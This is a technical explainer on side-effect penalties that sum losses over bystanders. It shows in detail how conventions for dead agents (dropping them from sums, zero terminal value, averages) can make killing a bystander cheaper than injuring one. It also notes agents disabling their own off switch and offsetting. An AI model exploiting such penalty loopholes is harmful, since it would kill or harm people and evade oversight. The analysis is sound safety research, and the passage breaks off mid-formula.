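# Whether an agent ceasing to exist counts as a loss in side-effect penalties that sum over agents

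## What is a side-effect penalty that counts other agents?

A side-effect penalty is a term in an artificial agent's reward that lowers the reward when the agent changes its surroundings more than its task requires. Some of these penalties add up how much worse off the change leaves each nearby person or machine, and subtract the total from the reward. The designer of such a penalty has to decide what number to use when one of those others dies or stops working for good, because it then no longer has a situation to measure. This decision involves a version of a question philosophers have disputed since antiquity, which is whether death is a loss to the one who dies.

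### Why a stated goal leaves things out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives an example that later writers have reused. A robot in a house is rewarded only for carrying a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands on the shortest route. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because that route is slightly quicker and breaking the vase doesn't change the reward.

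On the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. The broken vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone round it. If the robot were making an omelette, the broken eggs would not be a side effect, because it has to break eggs to make one.

The designer can penalize the robot for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the walls or short-circuit the sockets, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every possible disruption in advance. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so the robot has reason to wreck them for even a tiny gain in speed. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, because a home is already arranged roughly as its occupants like it.

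Current systems show the same gap. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the model also made a change the user had not authorised. The figure falls to 4.1% when ambiguous requests are excluded. The test measures how often models make unauthorised changes while meeting a goal, but not how much harm those changes cause. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls the worse cases "harmful success".

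### States, rewards and values

The penalties come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience which behaviour brings it the most reward. A state describes the situation at one moment, that is, where the robot, the box, the vase and the residents are. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as stepping left or standing still. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, perhaps with some randomness, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

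Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 when it comes with the next step, as 9 one step later and as 8.1 the step after that. The value function V gives, for each state s, the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from there onwards if it follows its policy:

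V(s) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the one after, and so on. With γ equal to 1 all of them count in full.

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) defines a terminal state in the usual way, as one that the agent can never leave and from which it can gain no further reward. Every later reward is zero, so the state's value is also zero. This value reflects only the absence of later reward and doesn't imply that reaching the state is good or bad for anyone.

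### Reward minus a penalty

Instead of listing forbidden disruptions, a designer can charge the agent for disruption in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at time t as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the ordinary task reward for taking action a in state s. The state s′ is the baseline, the state we compare the action's result with, and d measures how far the actual state deviates from it. The number β sets how heavily deviation is penalized. With a sensible β, the penalty outweighs the second or two that the robot saves by walking through the vase, but not the large reward for a finished omelette.

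A sensible β can be hard to find. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that designers often start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does its job. But the range of useful values may be so narrow that one step down takes the agent from doing nothing to doing damage.

Three baselines are common. The starting-state baseline is the state of the room when the designer switched the robot on. The inaction baseline is the state the room would be in now if the robot had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the room would be in if the robot had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing at the latest step.

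The baselines give different penalties when something other than the robot changes the room. Suppose a resident drops the vase while the robot is busy elsewhere. The robot is penalized for the broken vase under the starting-state baseline, but not under either inaction baseline, because the vase would have broken even if the robot had done nothing.

Using inaction from the start as the baseline has its own problem, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off before it falls. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescued vase remains a deviation from the baseline and the agent keeps incurring a penalty. The agent's best strategy is then to collect its reward and put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it penalizes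 each action only once.

But the stepwise baseline can miss slow damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it falls, the baseline includes the fall too. Comparing two simulated futures fixes this. In one the agent takes the action, in the other it does nothing, and in both it stays idle afterward. All of this assumes that idleness is harmless, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it would probably cause a crash if the system were driving a car on a highway.

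### Why count by agent

The formula leaves open what d should measure. Some definitions measure what the acting agent itself could still do afterwards, either which states it could reach or how well it could pursue other goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that these measures take the agent's perspective when they should measure human capability.

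Amodei and colleagues had already given the reason for preferring other people's perspective. They wrote that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the harms that one party's actions impose on others. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it. Breaking the vase matters, for example, because somebody owned it or will step on the pieces.

The size of a physical change is a poor guide to how much it affects other agents. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) restate their work in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, using the example of a robot chef in a shared student kitchen, where one of the students may have a severe allergy. A trace of the wrong ingredient on a pan hardly alters the kitchen, but it may put that student in hospital. Lindner and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which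 a chemical plant penalized for the mass of its waste will produce a small amount of poison rather than a larger amount of oxygen.

There is also some experimental support, though only from a toy world. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid in which a simulated person is trapped inside a large vat that the agent can smash. In one layout, an agent with only a penalty for side effects on the environment smashed the vat and freed the person in 0.3% of the final training episodes. Adding a separate term for the person's situation raised the rate to 99.8%. A measure that covers only the vat assigns the same penalty for smashing it whether or not somebody is inside.

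To count by agent, the designer must know something about what is good for each of the other agents. Krakovna conceded on AXRP that a measure with no information about human preferences is probably not useful anyway. She was less certain whether a measure that needs such information is any easier to build than a system that learns human values. That seems to me the most serious doubt about the approach, and it applies even to living people.

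### One term for each bystander

Call the AI system whose reward contains the penalty the acting agent, and any other agent that its actions can affect, human or artificial, a bystander. The agent-indexed penalty then has one term for each bystander:

penalty = Σ over i in N of max(0, Vᵢ(baseline) − Vᵢ(outcome))

The index set N contains the bystanders included in the sum, and Vᵢ is the value function of bystander i. Each loss term is the amount by which that bystander's value falls below its value in the baseline, or zero if the bystander is no worse off.

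In an invented example, Ana and Ben live in the house with the robot. In the baseline, where the vase is whole and the box is undelivered, Ana's value is 50 and Ben's is 40. Ben wants the box, so delivering it by either route raises his value to 41. The straight route breaks Ana's vase and lowers her value to 44. Her loss term is then 6 and Ben's is 0, so the penalty is 6. The route round the vase has a penalty of 0. If the straight route earns the robot 1 extra unit of task reward, the robot will go round the vase whenever β is greater than one sixth.

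The formula is a special case of what Krakovna and colleagues call value-difference measures, which are weighted sums of differences in value over any set of "sources of value". Here the sources are the bystanders, each with a weight of 1. Alamdari and colleagues use nearly the same quantity when they reward the acting agent with the smaller of V(outcome) and V(start). That smaller number equals V(start) − max(0, V(start) − V(outcome)). The agent cannot change V(start), so it can influence only the loss term. Alamdari and colleagues average this reward over possible value functions, which may or may not belong to separate agents, and apply it once, when the acting agent's task ends.

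A designer who adopts the agent-indexed form still has four things to settle.

1. Who is in N? The residents, surely, but perhaps also guests, the dog and the robot vacuum cleaner. Alamdari and colleagues would extend consideration as far as waterways and the climate, and they allow an index to stand for a group as well as an individual.

2. What does Vᵢ measure? It can be the future reward that the bystander expects. The acting agent seldom knows this, so Alamdari and colleagues give it a probability distribution over value functions the bystander might have. Heitzig and Potham avoid guessing at anyone's actual goals and measure how well a person could attain each of a wide range of possible ones.

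3. Which baseline is used? Besides the differences already described, this choice affects which deaths count against the acting agent.

4. How do the terms combine? The plain sum treats a loss of 6 alike whoever bears it. Alamdari and colleagues also consider a separate weight for each agent, heavier weights for those who are doing badly, and a rule that looks only at the worst-off.

The weight an acting agent gives to others can change its behaviour a good deal. In one example from Alamdari and colleagues, Alice loses 20 whenever somebody walks over her flowers, and the short way to the exit runs through her garden. An acting agent that gives her no weight tramples the flowers. With a weight of 1, it takes the longer path. With a weight of 10, it takes a loss of 50 to build a fence, which makes a third agent, Bob, take the longer path as well.

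The max(0, …) also affects how the terms combine. It stops a gain to Ben from offsetting Ana's loss, but a gain to Ana herself still could, so a robot that breaks her vase and then tidies her study may end up with no penalty. The alternative is to penalise every difference, up or down, which would penalise the robot for pleasing Ben. Neither version is plainly better. According to DeepMind Safety Research, the choice made little difference in most of its small test environments, but in one of them agents penalised only for decreases disabled their own off switch, while agents penalised for all differences left it alone.

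### The missing number

All of these choices assume that each bystander on the list has a value in the outcome. Ana has one with or without her vase. But Alamdari and colleagues open their paper with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent to buy coffee kills everyone in the shop who stands in its way. In this report, a removal is any event after which a bystander no longer exists or no longer functions as an agent in the environment. Deaths and the crushing of the vacuum cleaner are both removals.

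When a bystander is removed, only one of the two values in its loss term is defined. Vᵢ(baseline) is the value of the life the bystander would have had. Vᵢ(outcome) is supposed to be the value of the future the bystander can expect from the new state, but the bystander doesn't exist in that state. The designer therefore has to either assign Vᵢ(outcome) a value or drop the term from the sum.

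## How can removing an agent make the penalty smaller?

In this report's invented example, a robot has to carry a tray down a narrow corridor where a man called Bo is standing. Two other people, Ana and Cy, are elsewhere in the building. Each of the three has a value of 10 in the baseline. The robot can wait until Bo moves, which harms nobody but takes time; shove past him, which breaks his wrist and lowers his value to 4; or kill him. None of these options affects Ana or Cy. The calculations that use this example are also this report's own, not results from a published experiment.

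Shoving Bo incurs a penalty of 6. Killing him should incur a larger one, since almost anyone would rather have a broken wrist than die. Whether it does depends on how the designer handles the missing value, Vᵢ(outcome). Under several ordinary choices, killing him incurs a smaller penalty than shoving him, and under one of them killing him can be rewarded.

### Leaving the dead out of the sum

The easiest thing to do with a missing value is to skip it. A program that computes the penalty might go through the bystanders who exist after the action and add up their losses:

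penalty = Σ over i in N(outcome) of max(0, Vᵢ(baseline) − Vᵢ(outcome))

This formula differs from the earlier one only in that the index set depends on the outcome. After the shove, N(outcome) contains Ana, Bo and Cy, and the penalty is 0 + 6 + 0 = 6. After the killing, it contains only Ana and Cy, so the sum has no term for Bo's loss and the penalty is 0 + 0 = 0.

Raising β, the weight on the penalty, doesn't help. Suppose the robot loses 3 units of task reward by waiting, 2 by killing Bo (because of the effort involved) and none by shoving him. With the weighted penalties added, the total losses are 3 for waiting, 2 for killing and 6β for shoving. When β is 0.1, the loss from shoving is 0.6, so the robot shoves Bo. When β is above one third, that loss exceeds 2, so the robot kills him instead. No value of β makes the robot wait, because killing has zero penalty and its total loss stays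 at 2. A designer who raises β to stop the shoving may therefore cause the robot to kill. The common practice of starting with a high β and gradually lowering it assumes that the agent does nothing when β is high, but here the robot kills Bo.

This matters even if the robot has no separate killing action. Suppose that a shove kills Bo with probability p and otherwise leaves him at 4. The expected penalty is then 6 × (1 − p), which is 6 for a shove that never kills, 5.4 for one that kills one time in ten, and 3 for one that kills half the time. Because rougher shoves are more likely to kill and so have lower expected penalties, a robot that learns by trial and error could drift towards lethal force in small steps, each reducing the penalty slightly.

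The timing of the calculation matters too. Suppose a designer who skips the dead applies the penalty only at the end of the task, with the starting state as the baseline, as Alamdari and colleagues do. Early in the task, the robot accidentally breaks Bo's wrist. It will incur the 6 at the end if Bo is still alive, and it can avoid the 6 by killing him before then. The stepwise baseline removes this reason to kill Bo, because the robot incurs the penalty as soon as the wrist breaks.

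But a penalty that the robot incurs at every step gives it a reason to kill Bo early. Suppose the robot has to drill next to Bo's desk for ten steps, and each step of noise lowers his value by 2 compared with a step of silence. If Bo stays alive, the penalties add up to 20. If the robot kills him after the third step, they add up to 6, and if it kills him before it starts drilling, they add up to 0. The robot avoids the most penalty by killing someone it hasn't yet harmed, and it avoids more on longer jobs. With a discount factor of 0.9, the ten penalties total about 13 when valued at the start of the job, so discounting reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it.

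Even a penalty for the death itself may be too small. If the designer penalizes the robot 10 for killing Bo, his whole baseline value, that is still less than 20, or 13 with discounting. The stepwise baseline adds no further penalty, because at every later step Bo is dead whether the robot drills or stays idle.

### Counting a terminal state as zero

The designer could instead keep Bo on the list and give him a value after his death. Zero is the natural candidate, because a terminal state has a value of zero in reinforcement learning. Bo's baseline value of 10 might come from a reward of 1 at every step, with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and no end in sight:

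V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

If his value after death is 0, killing him is a loss of 10. That is more than the loss of 6 from shoving him, so the robot now has more reason to avoid killing him than to avoid shoving him.

But this depends on Bo's rewards being positive. Suppose another designer describes the same man with a reward of −1 per step. His value if left alone is then −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10, and the value of every other endless life also drops by 20. The terminal state is still worth 0.

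| Bo's situation | Reward of 1 a step | Reward of −1 a step |
|---|---|---|
| Value if left alone | 10 | −10 |
| Value after the shove | 4 | −16 |
| Value after death | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of the shove | loss of 6 | loss of 6 |
| Effect of death | loss of 10 | gain of 10 |

The two descriptions differ only in how they treat death. Adding a constant c to the reward for each step adds c / (1 − γ) to the value of every life that never ends, which here is 2 / 0.1 = 20. Bo's preferences between endless lives are therefore the same under both descriptions, and equally strong. The constant adds nothing to the value of a terminal state, so it alone determines whether death counts as a loss or a gain. A designer learns nothing about the constant from watching Bo choose between tea and coffee, because Bo would make the same choices whatever its value.

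Even when Bo's reward is positive, killing him can carry a smaller penalty than injuring him. At a reward of 0.5 per step, his value is 5. A shove that breaks his wrist lowers it by 6, to −1, while killing him lowers it by only 5, to 0. In general, under the zero convention, killing carries a smaller penalty than injuring whenever the injury would leave the bystander with a value below zero.

The constant also affects slow deaths. Suppose the robot poisons Bo so that he has only five steps left. If each step is described as worth 1 to him, the poison lowers his value by about 5.9, to 4.1. If each step is described as worth −1, it raises his value by the same amount, to about −4.1, because he has fewer bad steps to get through.

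The max(0, …) in the penalty stops Bo's death from cancelling harm to other people, but it doesn't ensure that his death is penalized. At 1 a step the max changes nothing, because 10 − 0 is already positive. At −1 a step the difference is −10 − 0 = −10, which the max turns into 0, so killing Bo adds no penalty, just as when the program skipped him. Without the max, the −10 would go into the sum, and the robot could take 5 from Ana and 5 from Cy, kill Bo, and have a total penalty of 0.

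If the designer penalises differences in both directions, killing Bo adds 10 to the penalty under either description. But then killing someone whose value is exactly 0 adds nothing, and making Bo better off by 10 adds as much as killing him.

Rescaling the rewards doesn't help, because multiplying by a positive weight can turn −10 into −1 or −100 but never into a positive number. Alamdari and colleagues point out that agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and suggest that the designer might even them out through the weight on each agent, although the right weights may be hard to find.

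Negative rewards are common in practice, because subtracting a little reward at every step makes an agent finish sooner. In *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) use a reward of −0.0025 per step for this purpose in a game where agents push blocks into a goal area. In Alamdari and colleagues' experiments, agents receive −1 per step.

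Alamdari and colleagues also rely on negative step rewards in a proof about the acting agent. Their penalty can give the agent a reason never to finish its task, because it faces the consequences for others only when it finishes. They show that the best policy always finishes if every step has a negative reward, future rewards count in full, and some policy is sure to finish from any state. Under these conditions, the total reward for carrying on forever would be infinitely negative.

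That is what a designer wants from the acting agent, but the same arithmetic applies to Bo. The definition of a terminal state doesn't specify whether Bo has finished his work and gone home or has died. If he receives a reward of −1 for each step at work, he avoids the remaining negative rewards in either case.

### A proof about an agent's own death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an agent's attitude to its own death depends on the reward range in the same way. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of a generally intelligent agent that can learn any computable environment but that no real computer could run. AIXI predicts what it will perceive next, and the probabilities in its predictions can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. If the probabilities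 add up to 0.7, there is a 30% chance that the agent perceives nothing at the next step and never acts again.

They prove that any policy has the same value under this definition as under the more familiar one, in which death is a state that the agent cannot leave and where its reward is 0 at every step. The missing 30% adds nothing to the expected reward, and neither does a 30% chance of endless zero rewards. Death's value of zero follows from leaving death out of the model, so nobody has to choose it.

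The program that skipped Bo when adding up losses gave him a loss of 0, the same loss he would have if his value after death were still 10. Leaving a dead person out of this sum therefore gives the same penalty as if the person were alive and unharmed. By contrast, leaving death out when adding up a person's own rewards gives that person's death a value of 0.

Martin and colleagues prove their main theorems for a version of AIXI that already knows how its environment works, and they assume it always has at least one action whose value isn't zero. If rewards are never negative, this agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Death is the agent's worst possible outcome when rewards are between 0 and 1, and its best when they are between −1 and 0.

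Martin and colleagues found this surprising because in the standard setting, where the probabilities add up to 1, adding a constant to every reward never changes which policy is better. In that setting the constant applies to the death-state too. If Bo received 2 extra at every step, dead or alive, his value after death would rise from 0 to 20 and his value alive would rise from −10 to 10, so death would still be a gain of 10. The preference reverses only when the reward for being dead stays fixed at zero while the other rewards change. A designer can avoid the reversal by writing an explicit death-state into the model, but must then choose its reward.

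They suggest that this effect might stop an agent from improving itself to a dangerous level, because an agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it became capable enough to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design problem.

Martin and colleagues' theorems don't cover bystanders, so applying them to Bo takes a short inference. The penalty uses Bo's value function, and any agent's value function gives death a value of zero if it leaves death out or makes it a terminal state. In the theorems, an agent with negative rewards ends its own life. Under the penalty, the robot acts on Bo's estimated value, so it has no reason to keep him alive, even though he may not want to die and the −1 a step is only someone's model of him. Martin and colleagues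 warn that agents people can build may behave differently from the ideal ones in their proofs. That warning matters less here, because the calculation for Bo needs only a sum of rewards and no theory of ideal intelligence.

Theorists still use the zero convention for purposes unrelated to death. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints* (2024) adds an absorbing state to a two-player game. The players can never leave this state and receive no more reward there, so what they do in it doesn't affect the value function. Zero is a good choice for that proof, but it doesn't estimate how well or badly anyone fares.

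### Averages and minimums

A designer may prefer an average or a minimum to a sum. An average keeps the penalty from growing just because the building is full, and a minimum protects whoever is worst off. Alamdari and colleagues took their worst-off rule from the principle, associated with John Rawls, that we should judge a society by the position of its least fortunate members.

Suppose the program takes the average and the minimum over the people who are alive after the action. After the shove, the values are 10, 4 and 10, so the average is 8 and the minimum is 4. After the killing, only two values of 10 remain, so the average and the minimum are both 10. The penalty for shoving is 2 if it is measured by the fall in the average and 6 if it is measured by the fall in the minimum, while the penalty for killing is 0 under either measure.

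So far this is the same result as with the sum. But an average or a minimum can also give the robot a reason to kill someone it has no prospect of harming in any other way. Suppose that before the robot arrives Ana is at 12, Bo at 4 and Cy at 8, for reasons that have nothing to do with it. With a sum of losses over the living, the robot gains nothing by killing Bo unless he is in its way. The average, however, rises from 8 to 10 when he dies. Removing a person with value v from a group of n people with average m changes the average by

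(m − v) / (n − 1)

which here is (8 − 4) / 2 = 2. The change is positive for anyone below the average. Once Bo is dead, Cy's 8 is below the new average of 10, and killing him as well raises the average to 12. The minimum rises too, from 4 to 8 to 12. A robot with a reward for raising either number does best when only Ana is left.

A penalty that counts only falls in the average wouldn't reward the robot for this, but it would let the robot offset other harm by killing someone. After killing Bo, it could take 2 each from Ana and Cy, leaving them at 10 and 6. Their average would be 8, the same as before the robot arrived, so the penalty would be zero.

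Giving more weight to people who are doing badly has a similar effect when the sum covers only the living. If the designer triples the weight on Bo's losses, shoving him adds 18 to the penalty, while killing him still adds 0. Increasing the weight to protect him from injury therefore also increases how much the robot can reduce its penalty by killing him instead.

Keeping the dead in the calculation with a value of 0 makes a death count as a loss when everyone's value is positive. In the corridor, killing Bo then lowers the average from 10 to about 6.7 and the minimum from 10 to 0, which is worse than the shove on both measures. But if Ana, Bo and Cy all receive −1 a step, each starts at −10, and killing Bo raises the average to about −6.7 and leaves the minimum at −10.

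If a designer averages losses instead of values, adding agents can lower the penalty, just as removing them can. The shove causes an average loss of 2 among three people. If the robot first switches on three cleaning robots that also count as bystanders and lose nothing from the shove, the average loss drops to 1.

### What simulation software does with dead agents

A designer can end up with one of these rules unintentionally, because multi-agent simulation software has its own conventions. *PettingZoo's AEC API*, a reference page for a library of multi-agent environments, describes a list called `agents`, which contains the names of all current agents and can shrink or grow during play. It also describes `possible_agents`, which contains every agent the environment could generate and stays the same through play and restarts. The record of rewards covers only current agents.

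*PettingZoo's Basic Usage*, a guide to the same library, explains that when an agent dies, the environment marks it as terminated and gives it one more turn, in which it must do nothing. The environment then deletes the agent from `agents` and from the other records that can change. A designer who writes a penalty as a loop over `agents` therefore leaves Bo out of the sum, perhaps without having considered how the penalty should treat death.

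A loop over `possible_agents` still includes Bo, but the reward record no longer has an entry for him. The programmer has to supply a value, and the easiest choice is zero. The fixed list also includes agents that the environment could have generated but never did, so if the programmer uses zero for every missing entry, the program treats Bo exactly like an agent that never existed.

*PettingZoo's Supersuit Wrappers* describes `black_death`, a function in the companion package SuperSuit that keeps dead agents in the environment, gives them observations and rewards of 0, and ignores their actions. The name refers to the black image, filled with zeros, that an agent sees when it dies.

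PettingZoo's SB3 tutorial, which trains knights and archers to fight zombies, uses `black_death` because its training code needs a constant number of agents. With this setting, a dead agent's records contain blank observations and zero rewards until the game ends. If a designer used such records to estimate each bystander's future reward, the estimate for a dead agent would be zero, whatever the living agents received. If living agents received −1 per step, death would look like an improvement.

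The tutorial's test script adds up rewards in a loop over `agents`, then divides the total by the number of `possible_agents`. In a ten-step game scored this way, if Ana, Bo and Cy each receive 1 a step and Bo dies after step three, the total is 10 + 3 + 10 = 23 and the average is about 7.7, compared with 10 if he had lived. With −1 a step, the total is −23 instead of −30, so his death improves the score by 7. Dividing by the number of living agents instead would change the average again. This has little effect on the tutorial's own results because its script stops each game at the first death, but it could affect anyone who copied the loop into a program that continues after a death.

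RLlib, another library, also separates the two lists. Its documentation, *Ray's Multi-agent environments*, tells programmers to keep a fixed list of possible agents and update a separate list of those currently alive. It also says that one agent's action can terminate another, even one that hasn't acted, so removing a bystander is an ordinary move that the software supports.

Cohen and colleagues give good reasons for these conventions in their paper on absorbing states. Many learning methods assume that the number of agents never changes, and a standard neural network needs the same number of inputs every time. Placing dead agents in an absorbing state keeps the number constant. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a common benchmark for teams of agents, a dead unit's observation is all zeros. This doesn't set the unit's reward or value, but a designer could easily treat those as zero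 too.

In a small experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a network to average up to ten numbers, each between 0.25 and 0.75, and filled the unused inputs with a fixed value. Fillers of 0, −1 and 1 worked, although learning was slower when more inputs could be missing. A filler of 0.4 failed because the network couldn't distinguish it from a genuine input. Giving dead agents a reward of zero creates a similar ambiguity wherever living agents sometimes receive zero too. If Bo's reward is zero, a program given only the rewards can't determine whether Bo is dead or alive.

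Their own method avoids fillers by giving the network information only about active agents. In two games where agents die or appear during play, it learned significantly better than an older method that used all-zero absorbing states, although the older method eventually found the best strategy too. Leaving out inactive agents is therefore sensible when training a team, but doing the same in a side-effect penalty would remove Bo's loss from the sum.

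The method still counts what happens after an agent dies. In one of the games, five agents must escape a dungeon. One of them has to run into a dragon, which removes them both and leaves behind the key the others need. Agents that learned only from rewards they received while active started to avoid the dragon, and the team escaped only about half the time, when an agent hit the dragon by accident. Cohen and colleagues solved this by crediting the agent that died with the reward its team earned afterwards.

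A designer could also value a dead agent at what the survivors go on to receive, rather than at its old value or zero. This suits the dungeon because all five agents share one reward, and the one that dies has no interests apart from the team's. But Bo has interests of his own. If the penalty credited him with the future rewards of Ana and Cy, his death would count as no loss as long as they did as well as he would have done.

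## Do published penalties count the removal of a bystander?

Some published penalties count the removal of a bystander and some don't, and few of their designers seem to have had removal in mind. Most of the published experiments give the acting agent no way to kill or disable anyone, so their results don't show whether the penalty would count a removal. Two experiments include one, of a person in the first and a cat in the second. For the other cases, we can calculate the penalty each formula gives when a bystander is removed. Any number below that isn't credited to a published experiment is this report's own calculation.

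### Rewards built from other agents' values

Alamdari and colleagues change the acting agent's reward at the moment it finishes its task. In their simplest version, it receives

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is its own reward for the last step, s′ is the state in which it finishes, and P(V) is the probability assigned to each value function that others might have. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients", which set how much the acting agent's own reward and the prospects of others count. Three other versions replace the sum:

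- The worst-case version uses the smallest V(s′) among all the value functions that have some probability.
- The negative-change version uses Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state.
- The worst-off-agent version works out an expected value for each agent, multiplies it by that agent's own coefficient, and uses the smallest result.

None of these versions drops a dead agent's value function from the list. The designer fixes the list before the acting agent starts, and each function assigns a value to every state, including those in which its owner is dead. The effect of a removal therefore depends entirely on the value assigned to those states. The definition of a terminal state suggests 0, while the living agents in these experiments receive −1 per step. Alamdari and colleagues treated others' values the same way in their 2024 restatement.

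They compared the first three versions in a grid where agents enter at different points to play with a doll, and the acting agent chooses where to leave it. With the expected-value version, the acting agent left the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case version, it shortened the walk of whoever had farthest to go. With the negative-change version, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have lengthened one agent's walk.

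Suppose only two other agents come, 4 and 10 steps from the doll, each with probability one half. Their values are −4 and −10. The acting agent can leave things alone, block a door so that the farther agent has to walk 14 steps, or remove the farther agent, whose value becomes 0.

| Action | Expected value | Worst case | Negative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves things alone | −7 | −10 | −7 |
| Blocks the door | −9 | −14 | −9 |
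| Removes the farther agent | −2 | −4 | −7 |

The expected-value and worst-case versions reward the removal. The negative-change version counts it as neither a gain nor a loss, because min(0, −10) is −10, which is also what the farther agent contributes when nobody touches it. The acting agent then gains nothing from the killing itself, but it can kill without penalty whenever that speeds up its task. If the acting agent has already blocked the door, killing the farther agent also cancels the 2 that the acting agent lost by blocking it.

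If every coefficient is 1, the worst-off-agent version gives the same numbers here as the worst case. If the designer triples the nearer agent's coefficient, that agent's −4 becomes −12, which is now the minimum. The acting agent then gains most by first removing the agent to which the designer gave the largest coefficient.

### Craft-World with a removal action

One published experiment gives enough numbers to work out how large this incentive could be. In Craft-World, a grid modelled on the game Minecraft, two agents each have to collect wood, a hammer and a key, make a box in a locked factory, and leave. There is only one key. Both agents act at the same time and receive −1 per step, and the acting agent's reward at each step includes α₂ times the second agent's reward. The second agent follows a fixed routine, taking the key if it is free and putting it back after making its box.

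Alamdari and colleagues report these total rewards after training, with α₁ equal to 1:

| Caring coefficient α₂ | Acting agent | Second agent | Total | What the acting agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | Lets the second agent go first |

The −123 includes a reward of −100 because the second agent can't finish without the key. Returning the key lowers the acting agent's reward by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the second agent go first lowers the acting agent's reward by 8 and raises the second agent's by 8, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1. Up to this point the coefficient works as intended, since raising it leads the acting agent to treat the second agent better.

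The published experiment doesn't let the acting agent remove the second agent. If the acting agent could do so at the start, for a reward of −c, the second agent would receive 0 from then on. The acting agent would then take its selfish route, for a reward of −24, and its total would be −24 − c whatever the value of α₂.

- With α₂ at 0.5, its best total without removal is −25 − 0.5 × 33 = −41.5, so it prefers removal if c is below 17.5.
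- With α₂ at 2, its best total is −33 − 2 × 25 = −83, so it prefers removal if c is below 59.
- With α₂ at 10, its best total is −33 − 10 × 25 = −283, so it prefers removal if c is below 259.

An acting agent with a coefficient of 0 would accept no loss to remove the second agent, while one with a coefficient of 10 would accept a loss more than ten times what it incurs from the whole task. The largest loss it would accept is 1 + 33α₂ for coefficients between 0.011 and 1, and 9 + 25α₂ for larger coefficients.

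The second agent loses 1 point for every step it takes, so a first agent that cares about it will prefer that it take fewer steps. In a related experiment where the agents enter one after the other, a high coefficient led the first agent to carry extra materials to the factory so the next would have less walking to do. Removing the second agent would also reduce its walking, to zero.

The exact limits depend on how removal works. If removal takes several steps and the second agent keeps losing 1 per step until it is done, the acting agent would spend at most 11, 19 and 23 steps on it at the three coefficients, respectively. The limit still rises with the coefficient, though much more slowly.

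The choice of 0 for a dead agent matters far more. A dead agent can't make its box either, so a designer could reasonably give it the same −123 as an agent locked out of the factory. Removal would then never be better than walking off with the key, at any coefficient. Designers can model death as a terminal state with no further reward or as a failed task, but they don't have to choose in an experiment where no agent can die.

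### What the acting agent can still do

An older family of penalties measures only the acting agent's own abilities, so they don't need a rule for scoring a bystander who no longer exists. Under these penalties, a bystander's death can't count as a gain because his rewards were negative, but it counts at all only if it puts something out of the acting agent's reach.

The relative reachability penalty of Krakovna and colleagues averages the loss of access over all possible states:

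d = (1/|S|) · Σ over s in S of max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(outcome; s))

S is the set of states and |S| is its size. R(x; s) measures how easily the acting agent can get from x to s. It ranges from 0, if the agent can't reach s, to 1, if it is already there. The undiscounted version ignores how long the journey takes, so R is the highest probability of ever reaching s.

Killing Bo, the man in the corridor, makes every state with a living Bo unreachable, so the penalty is always positive. Its size depends on how many such states the model contains, not on what Bo loses by dying. Suppose the robot can be in ten places, a vase can be whole or broken, and Bo can be dead or in any of nine places. There are 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 states, and the robot can reach all of them at the start. Breaking the vase puts half of them out of reach, for an undiscounted penalty of 0.5. Killing Bo leaves only 20 within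 reach, for a penalty of 0.9. But if Bo is bedridden and always in the same place, the model records only whether he is alive or dead, and killing him carries a penalty of 0.5, the same as breaking the vase.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. They give the acting agent a set of auxiliary reward functions Rᵢ and penalize any change in how well it could pursue them:

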